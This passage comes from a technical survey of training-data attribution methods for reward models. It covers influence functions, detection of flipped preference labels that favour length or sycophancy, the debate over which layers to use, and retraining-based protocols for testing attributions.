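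Each training set had 15,000 pairs. Min and colleagues reversed 6.56 per cent of the labels in one set to favour longer responses, and 4.17 per cent in the other to favour more sycophantic ones. They tested how well each method ranked the reversed pairs above the rest. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair ranks above a randomly chosen unreversed one.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
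|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the recorded choice | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from validation activations | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to nearest validation neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions clearly perform best. Ranking by low confidence finds few of the reversed labels, and so does the error weight σ(−Δrᵢ) alone, because the two rankings are the same. Distance does no better, even though Min and colleagues chose the best-performing of the model's 32 layers. They could also have included a simpler baseline that checks only which response is longer. The preferred response is longer in every reversed pair, and the reported rate of reversals implies that it is also longer in about 72 per cent of the other pairs. This baseline would therefore give an AUC of about 0.64,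 higher than every method in the table except influence functions.

An AUC of 0.8 also leaves many false alarms when reversed labels are rare. In the length experiment, catching 80 per cent of the reversed pairs would require flagging a third of the other pairs, and only about one in seven flagged pairs would be reversed.

Detection depends heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough for good detection, but the AUC was only 0.620 when the pairs came from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF. The method also requires deciding in advance which bias to look for. If the shorter response wins in every validation pair, any training pair that teaches the opposite will look harmful, even if the longer response really was better.

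A survey on the original HH-RLHF labels shows both the value of the ranking and this problem. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 most harmful-looking pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They judged 38 of the harmful-looking pairs to be correctly labelled and 15 to be ties.

### What retraining did to the reward model

Min and colleagues also reversed the labels of the pairs with the most harmful influence and retrained the reward model. The table shows its accuracy on the validation pairs where annotators preferred the shorter response and on those where they preferred the longer one. Together these groups make up the validation set, so the last column can be calculated from their sizes.

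| Training labels | Shorter preferred (%) | Longer preferred (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With added length bias | 49.9 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Then 3.28% reversed | 54.5 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Then 6.56% reversed | 59.4 | 40.8 | 48.8 |
| Then 9.84% reversed | 64.1 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| Original labels | 58.5 | 41.8 | 49.0 |

Min and colleagues emphasise the 14-point gain in the first column, but every figure in the last column is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Trained on the original labels, the model picked the shorter response about 58 per cent of the time, whether or not annotators had preferred it. Either these reward models had learned almost nothing about helpfulness or the published figures contain an error. If the figures are correct, they show that the selected pairs control the model's length preference, but not that correcting those pairs makes a better reward model.

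The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Reversing 6.26 per cent of the labels raised accuracy from 55.6 to 71.9 per cent on pairs where the less sycophantic response is preferred, and lowered it from 74.0 to 68.0 per cent on 150 pairs with the opposite preference. Across both sets, correct rankings rose from 206 to 225 out of 321. In both experiments, Min and colleagues measured the gain on the same validation pairs they had used to choose which labels to reverse, so the gain on new pairs may be smaller.

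### Guiding an annotator

In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who can label only a few pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218 training pairs. Both choose between responses by weighting HelpSteer2's human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gives verbosity a negative weight, while Bob gives it a positive one. Bob initially agrees with Alice about 73 per cent of the time.

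Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed how much each of his pairs influenced the loss on Alice's 432 pairs. They split Bob's pairs into a more helpful and a more harmful half, then trained a linear classifier to find the weighting of the four ratings that best separated the halves. Using this weighting raised Bob's agreement with Alice by an average of 15.8 points across five versions of Bob. Repeating the procedure with Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances instead of influence reduced the agreement.

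The reward model's own accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. The experiment also gives Alice and Bob identical ratings for every response, so they can disagree only about priorities. A real novice may fail to notice that an answer is wrong, and new weights would not fix that.

These experiments test whether a ranking of training pairs is useful, not whether an influence correctly predicts how one response's score changes when a pair is removed. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure their approximation error directly, because exact influences would take too much computation for a model of this size.

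### Removing harmful pairs

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, come closer to such a test because they remove pairs and retrain the reward model from the original checkpoint. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. To save computation, they left out the posts being summarised, so the model had to judge each summary from its text alone.

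They used conjugate gradient instead of DataInf and averaged each training pair's influence over 100 validation pairs. Their comparison method, gradient similarity, sets H to the identity matrix and so needs only the dot product of two gradients.

Removing the 10 per cent of pairs with the most harmful influence raised test accuracy by 1.5 points compared with training on all pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias say that this gain is not statistically significant, and the margin of error with 1,000 test pairs is about 3 points. Removing the pairs that gradient similarity rated most harmful worked about as well as removing pairs at random. However, gradient similarity was better than influence functions at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30 per cent it rated most helpful reduced the retrained model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30 per cent chosen by influence functions left accuracy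 at about 56 per cent.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters for recognising harmful pairs but not helpful ones, but another of their results makes this doubtful. The two methods largely agreed on which pairs were the worst, so removing the pairs each method chose should have similar effects. The apparent advantage of influence functions on harmful pairs may therefore be noise. The difference on helpful pairs is more credible, because it is larger and the methods chose different pairs.

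This study, too, tests only a ranking. A pair's average influence over 100 comparisons could be roughly right even if most of the individual predictions were wrong.

An earlier application to reward models has even less validation. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used DataInf on a 6-billion-parameter reward model to find preference pairs that might make a language model more biased or less truthful. They checked the scores against human intuition about selected pairs and overall trends on benchmarks, but did not retrain without the pairs. They justify the method by saying that the loss is convex. It is convex in Δr, and in w when φ is fixed, but not in the weights inside the transformer.

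Li and colleagues' version of DataInf ignores curvature between layers, so a pair's total influence is the sum of its influences for each layer. This makes it easy to leave layers out, but researchers then have to choose which ones to keep.

### The case against the last layer

Four years after introducing representer points, Yeh returned to the question with other colleagues. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer is a poor choice because many training examples share its features. The examples push its weights strongly in opposite directions, and most of the pushes cancel. Individual influences can then be large even though the weights hardly move. To measure this, the paper defines a cancellation ratio for a group of weights W:

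C(W) = Σ_c G_c / Σ_c |ΔW_c|.

G_c is the learning rate at training checkpoint c times the sum of the lengths of all the examples' gradients, and ΔW_c is the change in W between that checkpoint and the next. A high ratio means that W changes little relative to the total size of the gradients.

Yeh and colleagues first tested a small convolutional network that sorts news stories into four topics. They computed influence one layer at a time with TracIn, which sums gradient products over checkpoints. Then they removed the training examples that most supported a test prediction, retrained the network, and measured the change in its prediction for the correct class. A good method should make that prediction fall by a large amount.

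| Layer | Cancellation ratio | Average cosine between gradients | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1,863 | 0.035 | −0.077 |
| second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| third | 3,126 | 0.21 | +0.012 |
| last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −0.016 |

A language model's first layer is its table of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any processing. An example's gradient there is zero for every word it doesn't contain, so the influence of one text on another is a sum over the words they share. This influence still depends on meaning, because the gradient passes back through all the later layers. In one test, the gradients for "not" were similar when two sentences both used it as a negation, but weren't similar when one used it in "not only".

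On BERT, a small language model, the embedding method did far better than the last-layer methods. Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 supporting examples from a dataset of 50,000 toxic comments and retrained the model. The prediction for the correct class fell by 0.100 on average when the embedding method chose the examples, but by only 0.013 with last-layer TracIn and 0.008 with representer points or last-layer influence functions. These results average ten retrainings for each of 40 test comments. They are good evidence because they measure how removal affects individual predictions, which neither Min and colleagues nor Fein and Aranguiz-Dias do. On RoBERTa, another language model, the gap was much smaller relative to the variation between retrainings.

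Yeh and colleagues also found the repetition seen in representer explanations. The training comment that most supported one test comment was among the 20 strongest supporters or opponents of 39 of the 40 test comments. Even a simple count-based measure of shared words worked better than last-layer similarity, which suggests that details that matter for influence are lost by the last layer.

They limit their claim to networks trained as a whole to produce a single classification score, and say it may not hold if only the last layer is trained or if the model generates text. A reward model trained end to end is close to the case they studied, while a head trained on frozen features is not. On transformers, they compared only the first and last layers, so their results don't cover the layers in between.

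### The reply

Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute the cancellation explanation in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They consider one mislabelled and one clean training example, and two groups of weights, one with little cancellation and one with extreme cancellation. They prove that, for at least one validation example, adding the extreme-cancellation group separates the two training examples better than using the other group alone.

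For example, suppose two training examples both have a gradient of 1 on the first weight, but gradients of 5 and −5 on the second. If the validation example has a gradient of 1 on both weights, the first weight alone gives the two training examples the same influence. With both weights, their dot products with the validation gradient are 6 and −4. Only the second weight distinguishes the two examples, and its gradients cancel because they have opposite signs.

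The theorem proves only that such a validation example exists, not that it is typical. But the cancellation ratio is doubtful for a more general reason. When training reaches a minimum without a penalty on the weights, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero in every layer, so complete cancellation is a sign that training has finished. Removing one example can still have a large effect, because its gradient no longer balances the others.

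Vitel and Chhabra tested four language models, ranging from a few hundred million to 7 billion parameters, on eight language-understanding datasets. They added wrong labels, removed the 30 per cent of training examples with the most harmful influence scores, and retrained, using ten random seeds for each setting. The correlation between a layer group's cancellation ratio and accuracy after retraining was between −0.3 and 0.3.

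No layer was best for every model. On Mistral 7B, DataInf worked best with layers 8–15 and 0–7 out of 32, and the early and middle layers were also best on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. On the smaller RoBERTa-Large, DataInf worked best with the last quarter of the attention layers, while TracIn worked best with the word embeddings. On Llama-3.2 1B, nothing beat removing examples at random. The classification head was generally the weakest choice. Vitel and Chhabra therefore agree with Yeh and colleagues that the last layer performs poorly, but not on why.

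How the scores were combined mattered as much as the layer. An ordinary average over validation examples lets a few very large influences dominate, so Vitel and Chhabra use voting instead. In each layer, each validation example that the model classifies correctly gives k votes to the training example that looks most harmful, k − 1 to the next, and so on. On Mistral, voting moved TracIn on the classification head from twelfth place among the methods to joint first. It also helped DataInf but hurt a version based on cosine similarity.

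So the head did contain useful information about wrong labels, but averaging had hidden it. That doesn't make the head a good basis for explaining a single reward score, because voting works by pooling many validation examples, and an explanation of one comparison has only one example to use. With a single comparison and a single layer, voting leaves the original ranking unchanged.

The two papers also test different things. Yeh and colleagues remove the examples behind a particular prediction and measure that prediction again, while Vitel and Chhabra clean a dataset and measure overall accuracy. The reply undermines cancellation as a guide to choosing layers, but it doesn't overturn the finding that last-layer methods were poor at identifying examples whose removal changes a prediction.

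### What the reward head's gradient leaves out

For a reward model, we can write down exactly what is lost by using only the last layer. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the head is

∇_w Lᵢ = −σ(−Δrᵢ) Δφᵢ.

It contains the feature difference and the error weight, and nothing else. Let u stand for the weights of the transformer and Jᵢ for the matrix of derivatives of Δφᵢ with respect to u. The rest of the gradient is

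∇_u Lᵢ = −σ(−Δrᵢ) Jᵢᵀw.

This part describes how the pair pushes the transformer to change its features. If H is set to the identity matrix, as in gradient similarity, the pair's influence on Δr becomes

σ(−Δrᵢ) × [Δφᵢ·Δφ + (Jᵢᵀw)·(Jᵀw)],

where J is the corresponding matrix for the new comparison. An analysis of the head keeps only the first product.

That product may be most of the total or very little of it, and we can't determine which from the scores alone. For example, a network with one transformer weight u and one head weight w could have Δφ = ud and Δr = wud, where d measures some difference between two texts. For two comparisons with d = 1, the head contributes u² to the sum in brackets and the transformer contributes w². The head therefore accounts for a fifth of the total if w = 2 and u = 1, but four fifths if w = 1 and u = 2, even though both networks give every comparison the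 same score difference.

Including every layer doesn't help with pairs that the model learned early in training. The error weight multiplies both parts of the gradient, so a pair with a wide margin has a small gradient in every layer. An exact inverse Hessian can compensate, because the curvature is also small if all the pairs that depend on the same weights have wide margins. Damping limits this compensation. If every pair has Δφ = 1 and an error weight of 0.001, the gradient and the curvature are both about 0.001, and dividing the gradient by the curvature gives about 1. Adding damping of 0.01 to the curvature, the value that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias use, reduces the result to 0.09. TracIn addresses the problem more directly by including gradients from earlier checkpoints, before the model had learned the pair.

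None of the three reward-model studies measures how much influence a calculation using only the head would miss. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compute influence only for the LoRA weights, not the head. Li and colleagues add up the layers without reporting the head separately. Min and colleagues' gradients have 41,947,136 entries, exactly the number they would have if they covered a head with 4,096 weights and LoRA corrections of the size they use on all of Llama-3-8B's linear layers. If so, the head supplies only 0.01 per cent of the entries, although its share of the influence could be much larger. The experiments on layers by Yeh and colleagues and by Vitel and Chhabra don't include a reward model.

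The comparison would add little work to Min and colleagues' experiment. One could store the head's 4,096 gradient entries separately before compression, then rank the training pairs by the head alone, by the other layers alone and by both together. Testing on reversed labels would favour the head, because a wrong label directly affects the error weight. A harder test would use pairs that trained the transformer to detect something new, such as a type of factual error, and would retrain the whole model without them.

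## Testing example-based attributions by retraining

Several methods divide a score difference among preference pairs, and their answers can be far apart. An invented example, small enough to solve exactly, shows by how much. A reward head has a single weight w, and two training pairs have feature differences of 1 and 3. Training minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−wΔφᵢ)) + (μ/2)w², with μ = 0.411,

which puts the minimum at w = 1. The comparison to explain has Δφ = 1, so its score difference Δr is also 1. The first three rows of the table come from the attribution methods, and the last gives the actual drop in Δr after deleting a pair and refitting w.

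| | Pair 1 (Δφ = 1) | Pair 2 (Δφ = 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex decomposition | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Representer shares | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Influence estimate of removal | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Actual drop on refitting | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The convex decomposition attributes all of Δr to pair 1, because the new comparison has exactly the same feature difference. The representer formula also accounts for the error weights and attributes about a third of Δr to pair 2. Both sets of shares add up exactly to Δr, and both greatly overstate the effect of deleting pair 1. The convex decomposition also attributes nothing to pair 2, although deleting it lowers Δr almost as much as deleting pair 1.

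The influence estimate is right for pair 1 and too low for pair 2. It divides by the curvature of the whole loss, 1.01, but 0.41 of that curvature comes from pair 2 and is lost when that pair is removed. Dividing by the remaining curvature gives the correct value, 0.23. The same correction makes the estimate for pair 1 worse, raising it from 0.27 to 0.33, because pair 2's error weight grows as w falls, which limits how far w falls.

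All three methods rank pair 1 above pair 2, and so does refitting. A test of the order alone would therefore pass all three methods.

### Agreement with the model

An older test compares predictions without removing any training examples. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, count an explanation as faithful if a weighted sum over training examples predicts the same class as the classifier it explains. They trained the classifier and the sum together, with a penalty that keeps the number of examples small. On four small datasets, this sum matched the classifier's predictions more often than a sum over equally few examples fitted after the classifier was trained, and the classifier remained about as accurate.

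This agreement is worth checking, because a sum that doesn't reproduce the prediction can hardly explain it. But the check measures only the residual, so the first two rows of the table, which have no residual, would pass.

### Removing one example

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct test of a single example's influence, but in a large dataset, random variation between training runs can easily hide the effect.

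In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a careful version of this test on GPT2-small. LoRIF compresses stored gradients so that influence functions can answer many queries about a large model. For the test, they used only 1,024 training texts and chose 50 of them at random before computing any attributions. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the texts and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen texts, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed started from the same weights and used the texts in the same order. Deleting a text left its batch with seven texts instead of eight.

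For each of 487 test passages, they averaged the effect of each deletion over the seeds and compared these averages with the influence estimates. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the projected gradients without LoRIF's compression. The estimates therefore partly predict the effects of single deletions, but sorting texts by them would still put many in the wrong order.

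The conditions also favoured high correlations, because one text out of 1,024 matters more than one out of 100,000, and because Li and colleagues averaged the influence estimates over all 50 full-data models, while a developer usually has one. Their 95 per cent interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, comes from resampling the test passages, so it doesn't account for chance in which 50 texts they deleted. However, some noise probably remains in the measured effects even after averaging, which would keep any method's correlation below 1. Comparing the average effects from two halves of the seeds would show how high a perfect method could score.

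Part of the error comes from formulas that don't match the way the model was trained. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow an example's effect through every later training step. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is the gradient times the learning rate. But most large models are trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight and carries momentum from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining. In the retraining, they dropped an example from a single update and replayed the rest of the training, which is a narrower test than removing the example from the dataset. The table gives the rank correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates in three of their four settings.

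| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the formula for the right optimiser helps in every case, but the learning rate matters just as much. For the image network, the AdamW formula is nearly useless at one learning rate and good at the other. In a closer analysis of a similar network, almost all the error that remained after the correction came from treating the effect of a removal as linear. That error grows with step size and accumulates over the steps after the removal.

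A correlation measured for one training recipe therefore doesn't reliably predict the correlation for another. Influence estimates will also tend to be worst for examples from early in training, which in a reward model may be the pairs that most shaped the features. Deng and colleagues derive a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining, and the rank correlation between their estimates and the measured errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. Someone explaining a reward score could use these error estimates to mark the pairs whose estimated influence is doubtful.

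### Removing many examples

Deleting a group produces a larger effect, which is easier to see above the noise. It can also reveal what redundant examples teach together.

Li and colleagues tried this on the full WikiText-103 corpus, divided into 232,585 blocks of text. For each of ten test passages, they deleted the blocks that LoRIF ranked highest or lowest and retrained GPT2-small with three seeds. The table shows the average change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the passage.

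| Blocks deleted | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The right-hand column is more convincing because the passages became easier to predict even though deleting data also shortened the training, which should make predictions worse. Some of the increase in the middle column must come from the shorter training. Li and colleagues compared LoRIF with LoGRA, which gave similar results, but not with random deletions of the same size, so the table doesn't show how much of the 13.11 points depends on the choice of blocks.

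The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random groups instead. One draws many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and trains a model on each. For a given test input, each subset S then has a predicted value, the sum of the attributions τᵢ of its members, and a measured value, the output f(S) of the model trained on it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two:

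LDS = Spearman correlation over subsets of (Σ_{i∈S} τᵢ, f(S)).

Li and colleagues used 100 halves of WikiText-103 and trained five models on each to reduce the noise.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| Similarity of last-layer vectors | 0.010 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.058 |
| LoGRA | 0.312 |
| LoRIF | 0.343 |
| EK-FAC, with uncompressed gradients | 0.394 |

EK-FAC does best but took 20 hours to answer the 487 queries, compared with about five minutes for LoRIF. Last-layer similarity predicted almost nothing about the effects of retraining. This result matters most for explanations of reward scores, because last-layer similarity is close to ranking training pairs by their distance in φ. The method might work better for a reward model, though, because a reward score depends only on the vector at the last token, which is where Li and colleagues compared vectors. A language model's loss depends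 on its predictions at every token.

One weakness of LDS is that it can miss attributions of the wrong size, because it is a rank correlation. In the two-pair example, training on neither pair, on pair 2 alone, on pair 1 alone and on both gives score differences of 0, 0.73, 0.77 and 1. The sums of the representer shares for these subsets are 0, 0.35, 0.65 and 1. The order is the same, so the representer shares get a perfect LDS, even though the share of pair 1 is 2.4 times the effect of deleting it. The convex decomposition gets an LDS of 0.89 while giving pair 2 no credit. Fitting a line to the predicted and measured changes would reveal these errors in size.

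A sum over half the dataset also depends very little on any five examples. A method could therefore have a good LDS and still put the wrong five at the top of its list, and readers usually see only those five.

### Why reinforcement learning makes removal harder to measure

In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so removing one sample slightly changes the policy and therefore all the data it collects afterwards. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extend influence functions to this case in *RL-IF*. They explain that deleting a single sample often has a negligible effect on the final policy, while randomness in the environment makes the retrained policies vary widely.

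They therefore relied mainly on LDS. On two simulated robots that learn to move, they deleted 100 random sets of 4,096 samples and retrained 32 times without each set, with fresh data each time. Their method had an LDS of 0.19 on one robot and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. These correlations are low, even with 32 runs per set.

In FrozenLake, a simple grid game, 256 retraining runs made it possible to measure the effects of single deletions. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.69 for the full method, 0.46 for a version that ignores changes in later data, and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two correlations have standard errors of about 0.16, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

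RLHF uses both fixed preference pairs and language model responses that come from a changing policy. A test that measures how a pair affects those responses, such as XRLHF's unlearning test, includes the noise of reinforcement learning. The reward model's score on a fixed response doesn't include that noise, so an explanation of a score should be tested on the score.

### Training on the selected examples

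Another test, which takes less compute, is to train the finished model a little more on the examples cited in the explanation. If those examples support an output, that output should become more likely. Li and colleagues used this test for models too large to retrain. On OLMo-3-7B, one training step on the eight highest-ranked examples raised the probability of the model's response by 0.99 per cent with LoRIF, 0.55 per cent with LoGRA and 0.14 per cent with last-layer similarity. On GPT2-small, where they could compare the two tests, methods with a higher LDS generally did better on this one too.

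The step measures how training on an example would change the reward model now, so it misses preference pairs that the model learned early and already ranks by a wide margin. A pair that was never in the training data can also easily pass this test.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, avoid even the single step. They ask how well a short list of examples represents the output that it is supposed to explain. If g is the loss gradient of the test output and g₁ to g_k are those of the selected examples, they look for the mixture Σᵢ tᵢgᵢ closest to g, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The selection relevance score, in decibels, is

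10 log₁₀ (average |g|² / average |g − Σᵢ tᵢgᵢ|²).

It is positive if the mixture is better than a vector of zeros, and 0 otherwise. This applies SimplEx's idea to gradients instead of feature vectors.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models of up to about a billion parameters and selected between 1 and 25 examples from 86,600. Common strategies, such as taking the examples with the highest influence, often scored below random selections of the same size. They cite earlier findings that the same outliers top many lists and that the top examples tend to repeat each other. Their own strategy makes better use of a short list by choosing a few of the 100 most influential examples that also represent the others.

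The score may exaggerate how badly the influential examples do. Because the weights must add up to 1, a mixture can't shrink a long gradient. Suppose the list has one example, whose gradient points in the same direction as g but is three times as long. The remaining error is twice the length of g, so the score is −6 decibels, while an example with no gradient scores 0. Highly influential examples tend to have long gradients, so this rule may explain part of the random lists' advantage.

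Schoenegger and Roth also checked the score by fine-tuning the model for one step on each selection, and report that the score can predict whether the selection supports or undermines the original output. But both measures use gradients of the finished model, and for a small step the change in the output is roughly a sum of dot products between those gradients, so some agreement is expected. The score is a reasonable way to avoid showing a reader five versions of the same example, but it doesn't measure what any example did in training.

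### Rewriting the selected examples

A retraining test can also keep an example and change its response. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find the 2.5 per cent of instruction-tuning examples that should most encourage a language model to decline to answer unanswerable questions, and the 2.5 per cent that should most discourage this. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight, or replaced its responses, and retrained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

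Deleting or doubling the attributed examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and using other weights didn't help. Rewriting the same examples changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of such requests, where higher is safer. The model trained on unchanged data scored 0.841. "Encouraging" and "discouraging" refer to the influence function's predictions.

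| Change to the examples | Encouraging set | Discouraging set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten against refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the encouraging set lowered the score and doubling that of the discouraging set raised it, the reverse of what the influence function predicts. Scores for the random sets changed by similar amounts, so these differences may be noise. Only the last row shows a large effect, and even there the choice of examples doesn't always matter. On another benchmark of harmful requests, rewriting the encouraging set against refusal lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, and rewriting the random set lowered it to 0.346.

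Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find examples with leverage that reweighting doesn't reveal. The simplest way to rewrite a preference pair is to swap the preferred and rejected responses. This would be much more powerful than deleting the pair because it changes the gradient for the head by more. A pair with margin m contributes −σ(−m)Δφ to that gradient. Deleting the pair removes this term, while swapping the responses replaces it with σ(m)Δφ. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, swapping changes the gradient by the whole of Δφ, however small the error weight σ(−m) was. For a pair with a margin of 6, the change is about 400 times as large as for deletion.

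The order of the pairs can change as well. In the two-pair example, refitting after each intervention gives the following changes in Δr.

| Intervention | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the pair | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| Double its weight | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Swap its responses | −0.63 | −1.37 |

Pair 1 matters more for deletion and doubling, while pair 2 matters twice as much for swapping. Both orders are valid because they are useful for different decisions. A developer who suspects a wrong label needs to know the effect of swapping, while one who is deciding whether to drop a data source needs to know the effect of deletion. An explanation that describes a pair as "the most influential" therefore needs to specify the intervention. Swapping is also poor evidence of what the model learned from a pair, because it trains the model on the reversed preference as well as removing the original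 one.

### A protocol for reward models

The following protocol is a synthesis of these tests and of the earlier results on reward models, not an established standard.

1. **Explain a score difference.** Choose a reference response to the same prompt and explain Δr. If the method writes Δφ as a mixture of training differences, report how much of Δφ and how much of Δr the mixture misses. Fix the comparisons and the sets of pairs to delete before retraining anything.

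2. **Compare the attributions with head refits.** Save Δφ for every training pair, fit w with a fixed penalty, and check that the fitted head gives roughly the same Δr as the original model. Then delete pairs and refit. Refits have no seed noise, so even single deletions have measurable effects. A method that fails here has failed on the easiest version of the problem.

3. **Retrain the whole model on subsets.** Start from the checkpoint before preference training, and use the same seeds and the same number of training steps for every subset. Delete groups of pairs, since the effect of a single pair will usually be too small to see.

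4. **Delete control sets of the same size.** One set should be random, one should contain the pairs whose text is most similar to the comparison, and one should contain other pairs on the same topic.

5. **Report sizes as well as ranks.** Give the slope of the measured changes against the predicted ones, the rank correlation, and how well the measurements from different seeds agree.

The difference between a head refit and full retraining is informative. To make it clean, fit the head in the same way after every retraining, so that the only thing that varies is the data. Write D(A, B) for the score difference when the features come from a network trained on dataset A and the head is fitted on dataset B. For a set S of deleted pairs, the effects are

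head refit = D(all, all) − D(all, without S),

full retraining = D(all, all) − D(without S, without S).

Subtracting the effect of retraining only the head from the effect of full retraining leaves the part that runs through learned features. Suppose D(all, all) is 2.0, D(all, without S) is 1.9 and D(without S, without S) is 0.5. Full retraining without S lowers the score difference by 1.5, while retraining only the head lowers it by 0.1, so the remaining 1.4 runs through the features. Training on the pairs in S gave the network features that distinguish the two responses, and with those features, the other pairs were enough to set the head's weights.

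The fourth combination, D(without S, all), requires only one more head fit. If it is 0.9, then changing the features first accounts for 1.1 of the drop, and changing the head afterwards accounts for 0.4. The two ways of dividing the drop differ by 0.3, and that part is due to the features and the head jointly. Reporting all four values is better than presenting one division as the only one.

The test needs control sets because deleting any large set of pairs changes a score, and deleting pairs about job interviews will probably change the scores of answers about job interviews. If deleting the text-similarity set has as large an effect as deleting the pairs that an attribution method selects, the method's use of the reward model's internals has added nothing beyond text search. Relevance ratings can't replace this comparison, because they measure how sensible an explanation looks, and a simple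 text search might do well on them too. On OLMo-3-7B, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the top example from LoRIF 3.04 out of 5 for relevance and the top example from LoGRA 2.49.

### Costs and objections

Full retraining takes much more compute than refitting the head. In a study with 20 comparisons and eight seeds, deleting three targeted sets for each comparison takes 480 runs. Five random sets shared by all the comparisons take another 40, and the models trained on all the data take 8, for a total of 528. An LDS with 100 subsets and five seeds takes 500 runs, and its models can be reused for any number of comparisons. About 500 runs is realistic for a reward model with a billion parameters and ten thousand pairs. For a much larger model, it would be better to test the attribution method on a small model trained with the same recipe, and to present its results on the large model as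 less certain. Full retraining also requires the original data and the starting checkpoint, which outsiders often don't have.

Seed noise is the most practical objection. Suppose Δr varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. Measuring an effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 would take 200 independent runs with the pair and 200 without it. For a group of pairs with an effect of 0.5, eight runs of each kind are enough if a standard error of 0.25 is acceptable. Using the same seeds in both conditions should reduce these numbers if runs that share a seed stay similar.

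Averaging over seeds describes how a set of pairs affects reward models trained in this way, but the user asked about one particular model. If the effect of a set changes sign from seed to seed, there may be no stable answer about the training data, and the explanation should include that caveat. The head refit can still be used in such cases because it keeps the particular model's features fixed.

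A second objection is that **effects do not add up**, so no list of individual contributions can be right. In the two-pair example, deleting pair 1 lowers Δr by 0.27 and deleting pair 2 lowers it by 0.23, but deleting both lowers it by 1.00, twice the sum, because either pair alone produces most of the combined effect. The objection is correct about lists of single deletions, and it justifies reporting the effect of a set next to the effects of its members. Shapley values computed from refits do add up to 1, with 0.52 for pair 1 and 0.48 for pair 2. But neither value is the effect of deleting anything, and computing them for thousands of pairs would take far more refits.

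The most fundamental objection is that removal alone may be the wrong counterfactual. Schoenegger and Roth describe an alternative from earlier work that removes an example but penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. Influence functions agree better with this alternative than with ordinary leave-one-out retraining. Schoenegger and Roth argue that it suits explanations because an explanation of one decision makes little sense for a model that makes a different one.

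This seems a weak reason to give up on removal. Someone who asks which pairs are responsible for a bad score usually hopes that the score would have been different without them, and a penalty on changed predictions works against that outcome. Choosing the question because the available method answers it well is also risky. Removal is clearly the right test for a developer who may delete data, while one who plans to correct labels should test swaps.

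A person whose answer received a low score may only want to see how annotators judged comparable answers. Pairs that are close in feature space, or even in wording, can serve that purpose without retraining, as long as the explanation presents them as similar cases and not as causes of the score.
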